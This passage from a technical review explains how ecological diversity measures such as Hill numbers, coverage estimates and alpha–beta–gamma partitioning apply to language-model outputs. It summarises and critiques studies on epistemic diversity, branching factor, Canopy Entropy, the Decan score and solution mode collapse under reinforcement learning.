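*What and Whose Knowledge?*, by Dustin Wright, Sarah Masud and colleagues, is the most complete application of ecology's methods to language models. It measures epistemic diversity, which the paper defines as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of outputs. The method has four steps.

1. **Generate.** The researchers put 200 prompts, such as requests for an essay, to 27 models on each of 155 topics. The models date from late 2022 to 2025 and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families. Each model answered once from memory and once with retrieval, which adds passages from web pages to the prompt. This produced 1.7 million responses.
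2. **Split.** Llama 3.1 70B broke the responses into 70 million separate claims.
3. **Cluster.** A small entailment model compared each claim with the six earlier claims closest to it in embedding space, and the program grouped claims that entail each other. It then split any cluster of more than 100 claims by embedding distance.
4. **Compare.** For each topic, the researchers estimated every model's coverage with Chao and Jost's formula, cut the samples to the lowest coverage of any model, and calculated the Hill number of order 1.

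Most papers skip the last step. Using equal numbers of prompts would have favoured the less diverse models, for the reasons Chao and Jost give.

The researchers used regression models to estimate the effect of each setting while allowing for differences between models.

| Source of claims | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| The same models with retrieval | 1,596 |
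| Web search | 3,111 |

Perhaps surprisingly, small models scored 219 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more, which narrows their answers, but did not test this.

Diversity rose over successive releases in every family except Qwen, though not at every model size. This contrasts with reports that it is static or falling. The largest gains came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, whose effective number of claims was more than five times GPT-4o's. GPT-5 had the highest average, 2,621, but web search averaged 3,110, 18.7 percent more.

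Retrieval helped some topics more than others. Across countries, the gain correlated at 0.73 with the diversity of the search results, which came from a US-region search. The researchers also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia pages in English and in local languages. The claims matched to English pages were significantly more diverse in five of eight countries, and the claims matched to local-language pages were not significantly more diverse in any.

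### How far to trust the claim counts

The score pools the claims from all 200 prompts, so it depends on both how detailed each answer is and how much the answers differ. A model that always gave the same essay, containing 500 equally frequent claims, would have an effective number of 500. The rise across releases could therefore come partly from more detailed answers, and it doesn't show that two users are less likely to get the same essay.

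Pooling also affects the coverage estimate, which assumes independent draws. Claims from one response are not independent, just as plants in one small plot tend to be of the same few species. When individuals cluster, Gotelli and colleagues recommend recording only which species occur in each plot. The equivalent would be to count how many responses contain each claim, which the existing data would allow.

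Clustering errors can also create false singletons, which raise apparent diversity and lower estimated coverage. An LLM judge found that 13.79 percent of the unclustered claims it checked belonged in the cluster it compared them with. In the dinner example, if one of the six dishes that model A named only once were a rewording of its most frequent dish, the correct coverage would be 0.76 instead of 0.71, and the correct Chao1 estimate would be 15.9 instead of 19.6.

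Microbiologists have the same problem when sequencing errors produce false species. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao replace the unreliable singleton count with an estimated one. Researchers could try this with claims.

The judge gave the clusters an average of 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion. A score of 4 means that most of the claims share at least one piece of information, which is a weaker condition than having the same meaning. Wright and colleagues made about 744 million entailment checks, and they estimate that using a stronger model, GPT-5, would have cost about $44,640.

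These errors affect the comparison with web search. The baseline uses the top 40 Google results for each topic, and its coverage was much lower than the models'. The researchers cut the search sample only where its coverage exceeded that of the model with the lowest coverage, so in other cases search was compared with samples that had higher coverage. Since diversity rises with coverage, they describe search's 18.7 percent lead as a lower bound.

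That reasoning holds if clustering errors are equally common in both kinds of text. But web pages have many authors, and their wording probably varies more than one model's, so the program may have missed more matches among the pages, which would inflate the search score. Search's lead over the average model is far too large for this to be a likely explanation, but its lead over GPT-5 is less certain.

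An appendix compares the method with two alternatives based on embeddings. The first clusters the claims by embedding distance alone. This reduced the rate of missed claims from 13.8 to 0.4 percent but also lowered cohesion from 4.17 to 3.48. The drop in cohesion fits Hoche and colleagues' finding that embeddings place contradictory answers close together. The researchers did not fully tune this alternative, so a better setting might narrow the gap in cohesion.

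The second alternative averages the cosine similarity between whole responses. By this measure, web search was still the most diverse, and GPT-5 was again much more diverse than GPT-4o. But retrieval and model size made no visible difference, and most model families barely changed over time. Wright and colleagues conclude that whole-response similarity is too coarse to detect the trends.

This is plausible, especially since responses could run to 2,100 tokens and the embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, cuts off most of a text that long by default. But both results could also be correct, because the two methods measure different things. Newer models could include more claims in each essay while their essays remain as similar to each other as before. Counting the claims that any two responses share would help distinguish these explanations.

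## Measures computed from the model's own probabilities

The exact probability of a language model's output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, whereas an ecologist has to estimate each species' share from the individuals caught. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure how widely a model spreads its outputs, without sorting texts into types or comparing embeddings. Most of this work uses open models, whose probabilities anyone can read.

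### Entropy over whole outputs

If every distinct text counts as its own type, the entropy of a model's outputs for one prompt is

H(text) = −Σ P(text) ln P(text)

and exp(H) is the Hill number of order 1, here an effective number of texts. Nobody can list every text a model might write, but a program can estimate the entropy from sampled paths:

1. Sample an output one token at a time.
2. At each step, calculate the entropy of the next-token probabilities, including the probability of stopping.
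3. Add up these entropies along the path.
4. Repeat for many outputs and average the totals.

Suppose a model is asked to name a dinner. Half the time it writes "soup" and stops. The other half, it writes "pasta" and then one of four equally likely sauces. The first step has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, and the choice of sauce has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. The step entropies add up to 0.69 for soup and 2.08 for pasta, and the average of these two totals is 1.39. Applying the entropy formula directly to the five possible texts also gives 1.39, which corresponds to exp(1.39), or 4, effective texts.

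The method works even when every sampled output is different, because each step of a sampled path gives the probabilities of the tokens that the program did not draw. By contrast, if a hundred sampled stories are all different, their Good–Turing coverage is zero, so counting strings shows almost nothing about how many more the model could write.

### The branching factor

Effective numbers of texts can be astronomically large, so Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert them into an effective number of choices per token. A tree with B equal branches at each of N steps has B^N end points. Setting B^N equal to exp(H) gives the branching factor:

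B = exp(H/N)

For long outputs, the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability can replace the entropy at each step, and it takes less computation. The difference per token provably approaches zero as outputs get longer.

Yang and colleagues compared base and aligned (post-trained) versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. They drew 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1, sampling at each step from only the most likely tokens that together made up 90 percent of the probability. The aligned models' branching factor was typically two to five times lower than the base models'. The gap could be much larger at the start of an output, where, for example, a base model had a branching factor of 12 and its aligned version had one of 1.2. Alignment affected the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of information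 in the prompt did.

The branching factor also tends to fall as an output gets longer, in both base and aligned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again. Because of this decline, a model with longer outputs can have a lower average only because more of its tokens come late. Comparing outputs cut to the same length avoids this problem. When Yang and colleagues did this, models trained to produce long reasoning had lower branching factors at every length than models that answer directly.

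Scores from different model families are not strictly comparable, because a tokenizer that splits text into fewer, longer pieces leaves more uncertainty at each step. Scores also depend on sampling settings. At temperature 0.6, on science and mathematics questions, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the aligned version. Compounded over 200 tokens, this small gap would give the base model about 100 times as many effective texts.

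### Canopy Entropy and the effect of length

A model with a lower branching factor can have more effective texts if its outputs are longer. A model that writes 50 tokens with a branching factor of 1.5 has about 600 million effective texts, while one that writes 200 tokens with a branching factor of 1.2 has about 7 quadrillion. Distinct-n is also biased by length, but in the opposite direction, so longer outputs look less diverse.

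Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, address this with Canopy Entropy. It is the expected sum of the next-step entropies along a path until the model stops, averaged over prompts. They prove that it equals the joint entropy of an output's length and content:

Canopy Entropy = H(length, text) = H(length) + H(text given length)

In the proof, an endless run of end markers follows each finished output, so each endless sequence corresponds to exactly one text and its length. By the chain rule, the entropy of the sequence is the sum of the expected entropies at each step, and the steps after the end add nothing.

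*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) points out that a text determines its own length, so the joint entropy is H(text). Canopy Entropy is therefore the whole-output entropy from the start of this section, averaged over prompts. It adds a useful split into length and content, each of which contributes 0.69 in the dinner example.

The branching factor comes from dividing each path's entropy by its length, averaging the results and taking the exponential. Dividing the average entropy by the average length before taking the exponential gives what Cheng and colleagues call generation perplexity. In their example, half of a model's essays have two words with 100 options each, and half have ten words with two options each. The branching factor counts every essay equally and comes to about 14. Generation perplexity is only about 4 because it counts every word equally, and most words are in the long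 essays, where each has only two options.

Cheng and colleagues tested base and fine-tuned versions of three models on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. For each task they used 100 prompts and drew 100 outputs per prompt, sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens at each step. The branching factor fell in all 12 combinations of model and task, by between 6 and 82 percent. Canopy Entropy fell in ten. Both exceptions were on stories, where the results from base to fine-tuned model were:

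| Model | Branching factor | Canopy Entropy | Correlation of length with entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 → 2.11 | 445 → 454 | −0.27 → 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.24 → 3.07 | 1,320 → 471 | −0.24 → −0.13 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 8.68 → 2.16 | 692 → 892 | −0.17 → −0.02 |

Gemma's branching factor fell by three quarters, but its total entropy rose because its outputs became much longer. The scores imply that the average output grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120.

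The last column shows the correlation between length and entropy per token (the entropy rate) among answers to the same prompt. Across all tasks, it was negative for 11 of the 12 base models and positive for nine of the 12 fine-tuned ones. The correlation was higher in the fine-tuned model than in its base model in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

Cheng and colleagues also measured semantic diversity by mean pairwise embedding distance and related it to the entropy rate in a regression that controlled for length, task, prompt and model family. The slope was nearly three times as steep for fine-tuned models (2.01) as for base models (0.69). They conclude that fine-tuning "fundamentally reorganizes" uncertainty rather than simply reducing it.

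### How far uncertainty is reorganised

Canopy Entropy fell in ten of 12 cases, and nine of those falls exceeded 50 percent. The two increases depended on the set-up. When Cheng and colleagues sampled from the 5,000 most likely tokens instead of the top 100, Qwen's 2 percent rise became a 25 percent fall, and Gemma's 29 percent rise shrank to 4 percent, well within the margin of error. When they put five worked examples in each prompt, Canopy Entropy fell in all 12 cases. Without examples, the base models sometimes treated an instruction as an unfinished document, added a sentence and stopped, which kept their totals low.

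The change in the correlation is better supported. The correlation rose in 11 of 12 cases with the wider choice of tokens and in 9 of 12 with worked examples. But Cheng and colleagues interpret higher entropy per token as more information, and "information" here means only unpredictability, so a passage of random words would score very high.

The steeper slope could also arise if embedding distance rises quickly at low entropy and then levels off, because outputs that already differ widely can't move much further apart. Fine-tuned models had average branching factors between 1.04 and 3.07, while base models ranged from 1.23 to 9.49. A single curve could therefore produce a steep slope for fine-tuned models and a shallow one for base models, even if both turned uncertainty into varied meaning in the same way. Comparing the two groups only where their entropy rates overlap would help rule this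 out.

The size of the effect also depends on how meaning is measured. With other embeddings, the fine-tuned slope was 3.2 to 4.6 times the base slope, and with the Vendi Score it was 2.8 times. When an LLM judge clustered the outputs by meaning, the ratio was only 1.7. That analysis used a somewhat different regression, but it is the most direct test of the claim, because embeddings also respond to style.

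There is reasonable evidence that the uncertainty left after fine-tuning tracks differences in meaning more closely than a base model's uncertainty does. But at the same length and an average entropy rate, fine-tuned models had lower semantic diversity than base models. The evidence doesn't show that fine-tuning preserved the variety of ideas or moved uncertainty from wording into meaning.

### Meaning and phrasing

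A direct test would measure the variety of meaning and the variety of phrasing separately, before and after fine-tuning. If each text has one meaning, the text determines the meaning just as it determines the length, so the chain rule gives

H(text) = H(meaning) + H(text given meaning)

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so the effective number of texts equals the effective number of meanings times the effective number of phrasings per meaning.

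| Model | Meanings | Phrasings of each | Effective texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ideas | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| One idea | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Two ideas, stock wording | 2 | 100 | 200 |

All the meanings and phrasings here are equally likely. The one-idea model has the highest effective number of texts and the fewest ideas. If post-training turned the first model into the third, the effective number of texts would fall by 90 percent without the model losing any ideas. The branching factor has the same limitation, since dividing by length doesn't separate the two terms.

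For long outputs, differences in phrasing probably account for most of the total entropy. The fine-tuned Llama model's Canopy Entropy of 471 on stories corresponds to about 10^204 effective texts per prompt, far too many for each to have a different plot.

Some evidence also suggests that post-training changes phrasing in particular. Yang and colleagues generated answers with the base Llama-3-70B, but took a word from a small aligned model whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment mainly steers a model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations already present in the base model. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was in wording and how much was in ideas.

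Semantic entropy estimates H(meaning) by adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing, which again requires sorting outputs into groups. Length can also distort the estimate, because each extra token makes an answer less probable. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) therefore uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token answer is about 1,000 times as likely as a 20-token one, yet the average gives them equal weight. This reduces the effect of length, but the weights are no longer the model's own probabilities.

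### Surprise at each further text

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, use the probabilities of a separate base model that reads the outputs. If the outputs repeat an idea or a pattern, the reader should find each new one easier to predict. The method needs only the texts, so it also works for human writing and for models whose probabilities are secret. Their "Decan" score takes three steps:

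1. Give the reader the prompt and the outputs one after another. Record its surprise at the last output, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the output's probability divided by its length in bytes. Average this over many random orders to get a.
2. Show the reader each output on its own and calculate the average surprise per byte, h. Coherence is C = 2^(−h), which is close to zero for gibberish.
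3. Multiply the two: Decan = C × a.

Khoriaty and colleagues tried the score on artificial sets of ten texts, with the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B as the reader.

| Set of texts | Surprise at the last text | Coherence | Decan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| One idea, paraphrased | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Several kinds of coherent text | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
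| Several kinds of text, words scrambled | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Coherent and incoherent texts together | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The coherence term removes pure noise but not partial nonsense, and the mixed set scores highest. The score also depends on how predictable each text is. If the texts have nothing in common, a equals h and the score is h × 2^(−h), which peaks at 0.53 when h is 1.44 bits per byte. Unrelated but easily predicted texts, with h at 0.5, would score only 0.35.

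Khoriaty and colleagues used Tevet and Berant's human-written sets for validation, both the full 6,000 and the 3,000 selected so that distinct-n would not help to sort them. The table shows the percentage of sets that each measure correctly classifies as having high or low content diversity, using the best possible cut-off.

| Sets | Decan | Sentence-BERT | Distinct-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,000: continuations | 84.6 | 89.7 | 74.6 |
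| All 6,000: replies | 72.4 | 83.0 | 73.8 |
| All 6,000: story endings | 71.7 | 86.7 | 74.4 |
| Selected 3,000: continuations | 78.5 | 85.0 | 51.4 |
| Selected 3,000: replies | 64.9 | 75.8 | 50.7 |
| Selected 3,000: story endings | 63.4 | 80.3 | 51.0 |

Decan still does better than chance on the selected sets, so it detects more than repeated words. But it trails Sentence-BERT throughout, and on the full collection it also trails distinct-n for replies and story endings. These figures may overstate its performance, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on this benchmark. They hoped stronger models would improve the score, but a 30-billion-parameter model did worse on 11 of 12 tests. They treat that result as preliminary because they did not repeat the run after fixing a bug in their code.

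They settled on the formula before testing it on four training stages of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, with ten outputs per prompt. On 150 general instructions, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RL. The stages ranked in the same order on 39 NoveltyBench prompts. On a story task, Yang and colleagues' branching factor also fell more during SFT than during DPO for this model (42 versus 21 percent), but for the 13-billion-parameter version it fell more during DPO.

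This is good evidence that the outputs became more predictable from one another, but the test used only their beginnings. Khoriaty and colleagues stopped each output at 100 tokens, then cut all the outputs for a prompt to the length of the shortest. They dropped 111 of the 300 prompts because this would have left fewer than 50 bytes. Yang and colleagues also found the largest gaps between base and aligned models in the openings of outputs, and a shared opening phrase would lower the Decan score even if the answers went on to say different things.

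## Separating useful variety from errors

A model that wrote random tokens would score very high on many of the measures described so far. Its outputs would never repeat, they would share few phrases, and its branching factor would equal the size of its vocabulary. Training that removes errors can therefore lower a diversity score without removing anything useful.

Suppose someone asks a model for a dinner idea 20 times. Ten answers name five dishes, twice each, and the other ten are each a different string of gibberish, so the richness is 15. If post-training replaces the gibberish with more mentions of the same five dishes, richness falls to 5, although the user has lost no useful variety.

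### Two remedies that can disagree

Both common ways to keep errors from counting as diversity start by testing which outputs are valid. A researcher can then count the distinct valid outputs in a fixed number of attempts, or discard the invalid outputs and measure diversity among the rest.

Suppose the dinner guest has a nut allergy, so only dishes without nuts are valid. One model names a valid dish 20 percent of the time, choosing equally among ten. Another does so 90 percent of the time but chooses equally among only three. If a model names a particular dish with probability p, the chance that the dish appears at least once in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Here p is 0.02 for each of the first model's valid dishes and 0.30 for each of the second's.

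| | Careless model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid dishes in 10 attempts | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Distinct valid dishes in 100 attempts | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| Effective number among valid answers | 10 | 3 |

With ten attempts, the careful model produces more different valid dishes, but the careless model is more diverse among valid answers. From 18 attempts onwards, the careless model also produces more different valid dishes. The count therefore depends on reliability, variety and the number of attempts. Diversity among valid answers doesn't depend on the number of attempts, but it doesn't show that four in five of the careless model's suggestions could harm the guest. A paper that uses either measure should also report the share of valid outputs.

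### Programs with no set purpose

Shypula and colleagues use the term "effective semantic diversity" for diversity among outputs that meet a quality threshold. To measure it without a human or AI judge, they adapted 108 problems from programming competitions. Each prompt describes the input format, gives an example and asks for a function that processes such input. It doesn't mention the original problem, so the model can choose what the function computes.

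The sample contained 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and always returns something. Two valid programs are the same type if they return the same results on every test input, even if their code differs. Programs that differ only on untested inputs count as the same type, so this test can understate variety but not overstate it. The threshold for validity is low, since a function that always returns 7 would pass.

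The comparison covers Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and versions of them with different kinds of post-training. The main score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32. Every kind of post-training raised this score above that of the base models. Models trained with RL scored 2.49 standard deviations higher than SFT models. DPO models scored only 0.39 standard deviations higher than SFT models, a difference that could be due to chance.

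The order reversed when Shypula and colleagues compared only the valid programs, with RL models 3.12 standard deviations less diverse than SFT models. The RL models wrote more distinct working programs because far more of their programs worked, even though those programs repeated each other more often.

Comparing only the valid programs required a different formula, because dividing by the number of valid programs would have introduced the length bias of the type-token ratio. Shypula and colleagues instead averaged a score over all pairs of programs. This average approaches a stable value as the sample grows.

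### How failures enter the pairwise score

The pairwise formula gives each pair of programs a score of 0 or 1:

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| Both invalid | 0 |
| Both valid, same results | 0 |
| Both valid, different results | 1 |
| One valid, one invalid | 1 |

The last row is a problem, because all failures together act as one extra type. If v is the share of valid programs and G is the Gini–Simpson index among them, the expected score is

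2v(1 − v) + v²G

A model that always writes the same program has a G of 0. If random typing errors, for example, make the program crash half the time, the model scores 0.50. If training removes the crashes, the score falls back to 0. Likewise, the careful dinner model's score would fall from 0.72 to 0.67 if it stopped suggesting nuts.

This flaw probably didn't affect the published programming results. According to the paper's appendix, most experiments counted distinct valid programs, and the pairwise formula was needed for the valid-only comparison, where mixed pairs cannot occur. Anyone who applies the formula to all outputs should score mixed pairs as 0.

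Shypula and colleagues' formula for stories already does this. An AI judge rates the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

The next table averages the raw results in the paper's appendix for Llama 3.1 and its Tulu 3 versions, over two model sizes and three prompt styles. All scores are out of 100.

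| Training stage | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 41 | 69 | 12.3 |
| SFT | 60 | 57 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 89 | 29 | 18.9 |
| RL | 90 | 27 | 18.5 |

The paper's statistical summary reports that preference-tuned models (those trained with DPO or RL) scored much higher than SFT models on stories, but these raw results don't show that. Across all 21 matching pairs in the appendix, SFT models scored 0.3 points higher on average. The gain over base models is clear, but from SFT to preference tuning, the rise in quality and the fall in variety roughly cancel.

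The RL models' higher quality and lower variety cancel partly because the formula counts quality twice, once for each story in a pair. If it counted quality only once, the SFT models would score about 34 and the RL models about 24. The formula therefore implicitly sets how much lost variety a gain in quality can offset. This choice doesn't arise for programs, because their validity is either 0 or 1.

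### Checkers that identify the solution

Many models learn mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives every correct one the same reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this training reduces the number of different correct solutions a model produces. Its benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem, with checkers that identify both whether an answer is correct and which solution it reached.

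| Task | Two correct answers are the same solution if they | Known solutions per problem (easiest level) |
|---|---|---|
| Finish colouring a graph so that neighbours differ | use the same colours throughout | 6.3 |
| Combine given numbers to reach a target | make the same calculation | 4.5 |
| Write a Python function that returns a factor of each given number | return the same factors | 229 |
| Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | pass through the same equations | 5 |
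| Plan a snack within nutritional limits | use the same ingredients | 18 |

The diversity score is the Gini–Simpson index over correct answers, which is the chance that two correct answers chosen at random reach different solutions. The benchmark never pairs an answer with itself, since that would bias the score. The effective number of solutions is 1/(1 − score). For example, if seven of eight correct answers reach one solution and the eighth reaches another, 7 of the 28 pairs differ, so the score is 0.25 and the effective number of solutions is about 1.3.

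d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven frontier models available in September 2026, with eight answers per problem.

| Model | Diversity score | Effective solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.320 | 1.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.302 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 1.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.239 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.226 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.215 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.142 | 1.17 |

None reached 1.5. Each figure is an average score over 13 combinations of task and difficulty, converted to an effective number of solutions after averaging, as Jost recommends. Results varied widely across these combinations. GPT-5.6 Sol had about 2.1 effective solutions on the easiest snack problems but only 1.05 on the graph problems at the third of five difficulty levels. It coloured all 1,024 of those graphs correctly, but 95 percent of its pairs of answers matched, compared with about 19 percent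 if it had used the valid colourings equally often.

Some of the concentration comes from the prompts. On the harder equation problems, GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost one additional solution per eight correct answers when the guidance on how to solve them was removed. Prompt wording is unlikely to explain the whole result, because without the equation problems the highest average is only 1.58 effective solutions.

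More attempts produced few new solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 480 problems 512 times each. Across the three difficulty levels, it found an average of 1.7 to 2.6 graph colourings and 4.9 to 6.9 of the 16 or 17 known sets of snack ingredients. On the Python problems, it found between one and four solutions, although the average problem had more than 200. Doubling the attempts from 256 to 512 added at most 0.3 colourings and 0.7 sets of ingredients.

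### What reinforcement learning does to correct answers

To measure the effect of training, d'Aliberti and colleagues applied three RLVR algorithms to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each of the five tasks, repeating each training run with five random seeds. Diversity among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way, and after training with one algorithm it did so on as few as 22.

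A problem counts towards the score only if the model solves it at least twice. Training changes which problems qualify, so the scores before and after training could describe different sets of problems. In a further test, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem on the graph and snack tasks and compared only problems that qualified both before and after training. With one of the algorithms, diversity fell in all 30 training runs across three models. This is strong evidence that the change in problems did not cause the fall.

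A count of distinct correct answers may not reveal such a fall, because the count can rise when accuracy improves enough. The two remedies also give conflicting results for some frontier models. The next table shows how results on 480 problems changed when the researchers switched off explicit reasoning.

| Model | Problems solved within eight attempts | Distinct solutions in eight attempts | Effective solutions among correct answers |
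|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 86.5% | 1.70 → 1.50 | 1.18 → 1.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.0% → 93.5% | 2.06 → 1.62 | 1.41 → 1.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% → 75.2% | 1.62 → 0.99 | 1.29 → 1.17 |

With reasoning off, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 produced fewer distinct working solutions in eight attempts, but their correct answers were more varied. A user who wants several working answers would therefore leave reasoning on, although a researcher who reported only diversity among correct answers might recommend turning it off.

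RLVR gives every correct solution the same reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a feedback loop: a solution with a small early lead appears more often in the model's attempts, so training reinforces it more often, and its lead grows. Their method, Re:Max, interrupts the loop by storing one example of each solution the model finds and training on all the stored examples equally. On Qwen2.5-3B, it raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 15 percentage points and the diversity score by 0.09, compared with the same algorithm without stored examples. Accuracy and variety can therefore improve together, at least where a program can recognise each solution.

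### When variety is worth having

Someone who needs one valid colouring of a graph gains nothing from a second. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that counting solutions doesn't show how useful an additional one is, but they tested one possible benefit, insurance against a change in circumstances. After the model had answered, they withdrew an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of four correct answers still worked. With one of the RL algorithms, training on stored solutions raised the survival rate by 20 percentage points on graphs and 10 on snacks, but by only 0.1 on equations.

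Other uses of a model need a different justification. Sarkar (2010), in *Diversity*, argues that no single reason makes diversity good in every context and warns against its "blanket endorsement". One example is wealth. If diversity means many types with equal shares, the most diverse society has many wealth classes of equal size, but few people would consider that a reason to preserve poverty.

Sarkar also shows how a purpose can determine the measure. Suppose a government can protect two of three sites. Sites A and B have 100 species each and share 95 of them, while site C has 30 species, none of which live at A or B. Ranking the sites by richness would select A and B, which would protect 105 species, while choosing A and C would protect 130. If the goal is to protect as many species as possible, the relevant measure is how many species a site adds to those already protected, which conservation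 planners call complementarity.

Estève and colleagues apply this argument to language technology. They find ethical reasons for wanting diversity, such as serving speakers of every language, and practical ones, such as better performance. A measure that suits one of these goals may be useless for another.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts the uses of language models into four groups. Variation counts as error in factual questions and reasoning (madness), and as creativity in creative writing and brainstorming (magic). Sameness can erase or stereotype minorities when a model describes people and cultures (sin), but it is the goal when a model must refuse dangerous requests or follow professional rules (heaven).

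The grouping explains why the same fall in diversity can help on one task and hurt on another. But its account of factual questions is incomplete, because variation is not the same as error. A model can give the same wrong date every time, so agreement between answers is reassuring only if they are also checked for correctness.

Dhingra deliberately leaves the choice of metric open, but different purposes call for different metrics. For story ideas, an effective number calculated over only the good outputs is reasonable, and its order should depend on how much rare ideas matter. For refusals, an effective number would be misleading. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once has an effective number of 1.002 at order 2, which indicates almost perfect consistency, but the single failure is what matters. For descriptions of people, Hill numbers are highest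 when every group has an equal share, whereas fair representation might mean matching each group's share of the population.

A single prompt can also call for agreement on some points and variety on others. In Dhingra's example, a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answers should agree on medical facts and never recommend a dangerous dose, but offer a range of treatments, including medicines and therapy. One diversity score for whole answers would mix differences in facts with differences in treatments. A researcher could instead split the answers into claims, check the claims about doses for errors and contradictions, and count the distinct treatments separately.

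## Diversity within one model and across many

A person who puts the same question to four chatbots may get four different answers or the same answer four times. Measuring the diversity of each chatbot's answers separately doesn't show which will happen. Ecologists have the same problem when they study several places, because four ponds with ten species each could have anywhere from ten to forty species in total.

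### Alpha, beta and gamma diversity

In 1960 the ecologist Robert Whittaker proposed splitting the diversity of a landscape into two parts. Alpha diversity is the average diversity within a site, and beta diversity is how much the sites differ. Gamma diversity is the diversity of all the sites pooled together. If alpha and gamma are effective numbers, then

gamma = alpha × beta

Beta is then an effective number of sites. This is the number of equally large sites with nothing in common that would produce the same total diversity. For four equally weighted sites, it therefore lies between 1 and 4.

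At order 1, the formula follows from a property of Shannon entropy.

1. For each site, calculate its divergence from the pool, Σ p ln(p ÷ r), where p is a type's share at the site and r is its share in the pool. The divergence is zero if the site has the same shares as the pool.
2. The entropy of the pool equals the average entropy of the sites plus their average divergence.
3. Taking exponentials turns this sum into a product. The exponential of the average entropy is alpha, and the exponential of the average divergence is beta.

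With language models, a site can be a prompt or a model. If the sites are prompts, alpha is the variety of a model's answers to a typical prompt, and beta is how much its answers change from one prompt to another. If the sites are models answering the same prompt, alpha is the variety of a typical model's answers, and beta is how much the answers differ between models.

Suppose four models each give one answer 86 percent of the time and a second answer the rest of the time. Each model has 1.5 effective answers at order 1, but the number for all four combined depends on which answers they share.

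| Answers the four models have in common | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Only the favourite | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Only the second answer | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Neither | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

A benchmark that scores each model on each prompt and averages the results measures only alpha, which is the same in every row. Adding more prompts or samples wouldn't reveal beta. To find it, a researcher has to pool the models' answers to each prompt and score the pool.

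### What the split requires

Researchers have to average the models' entropies before converting the result to an effective number. Averaging the effective numbers directly can make alpha larger than gamma, which puts beta below 1.

Beta also depends on how the models are weighted. Four models with nothing in common have a beta of 4 if they count equally, but only 2.6 if one of them handles 70 percent of users' questions and the others 10 percent each. Equal weights distort beta when some models are nearly identical. Two models with nothing in common have a beta of 2, but adding two versions that behave identically to one of them lowers beta to about 1.75. Beta stays at 2 if the three identical versions split the original's weight.

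In *How to partition diversity*, Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014) call dividing a site into identical parts "shattering" and require that it leave alpha and beta unchanged. Jost's earlier split fails this test because, at orders above 1, his alpha gives larger sites extra weight. Their alternative passes, but its alpha times beta generally equals gamma only at order 1. They accept this because they care more about comparing individual sites than about the product. With equally weighted sites, their alpha equals Jost's, so a study of language models that uses order 1 and equal weights avoids the disagreement.

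Their version also accounts for similarity between types by using Leinster and Cobbold's measure for both alpha and gamma. Suppose one model always suggests lasagne and another always suggests cannelloni. Beta is 2 if the two dishes count as wholly different, but 1.1 if they have a similarity of 0.8.

Small samples make models look more different than they are. Suppose four identical models each have the same 100 equally common answers, and a researcher draws ten from each. On average, each sample will contain 9.6 distinct answers, and the pooled 40 draws will contain 33. Dividing the pooled count by the single-model count gives a beta of 3.5 for richness, although the true value is 1.

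### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

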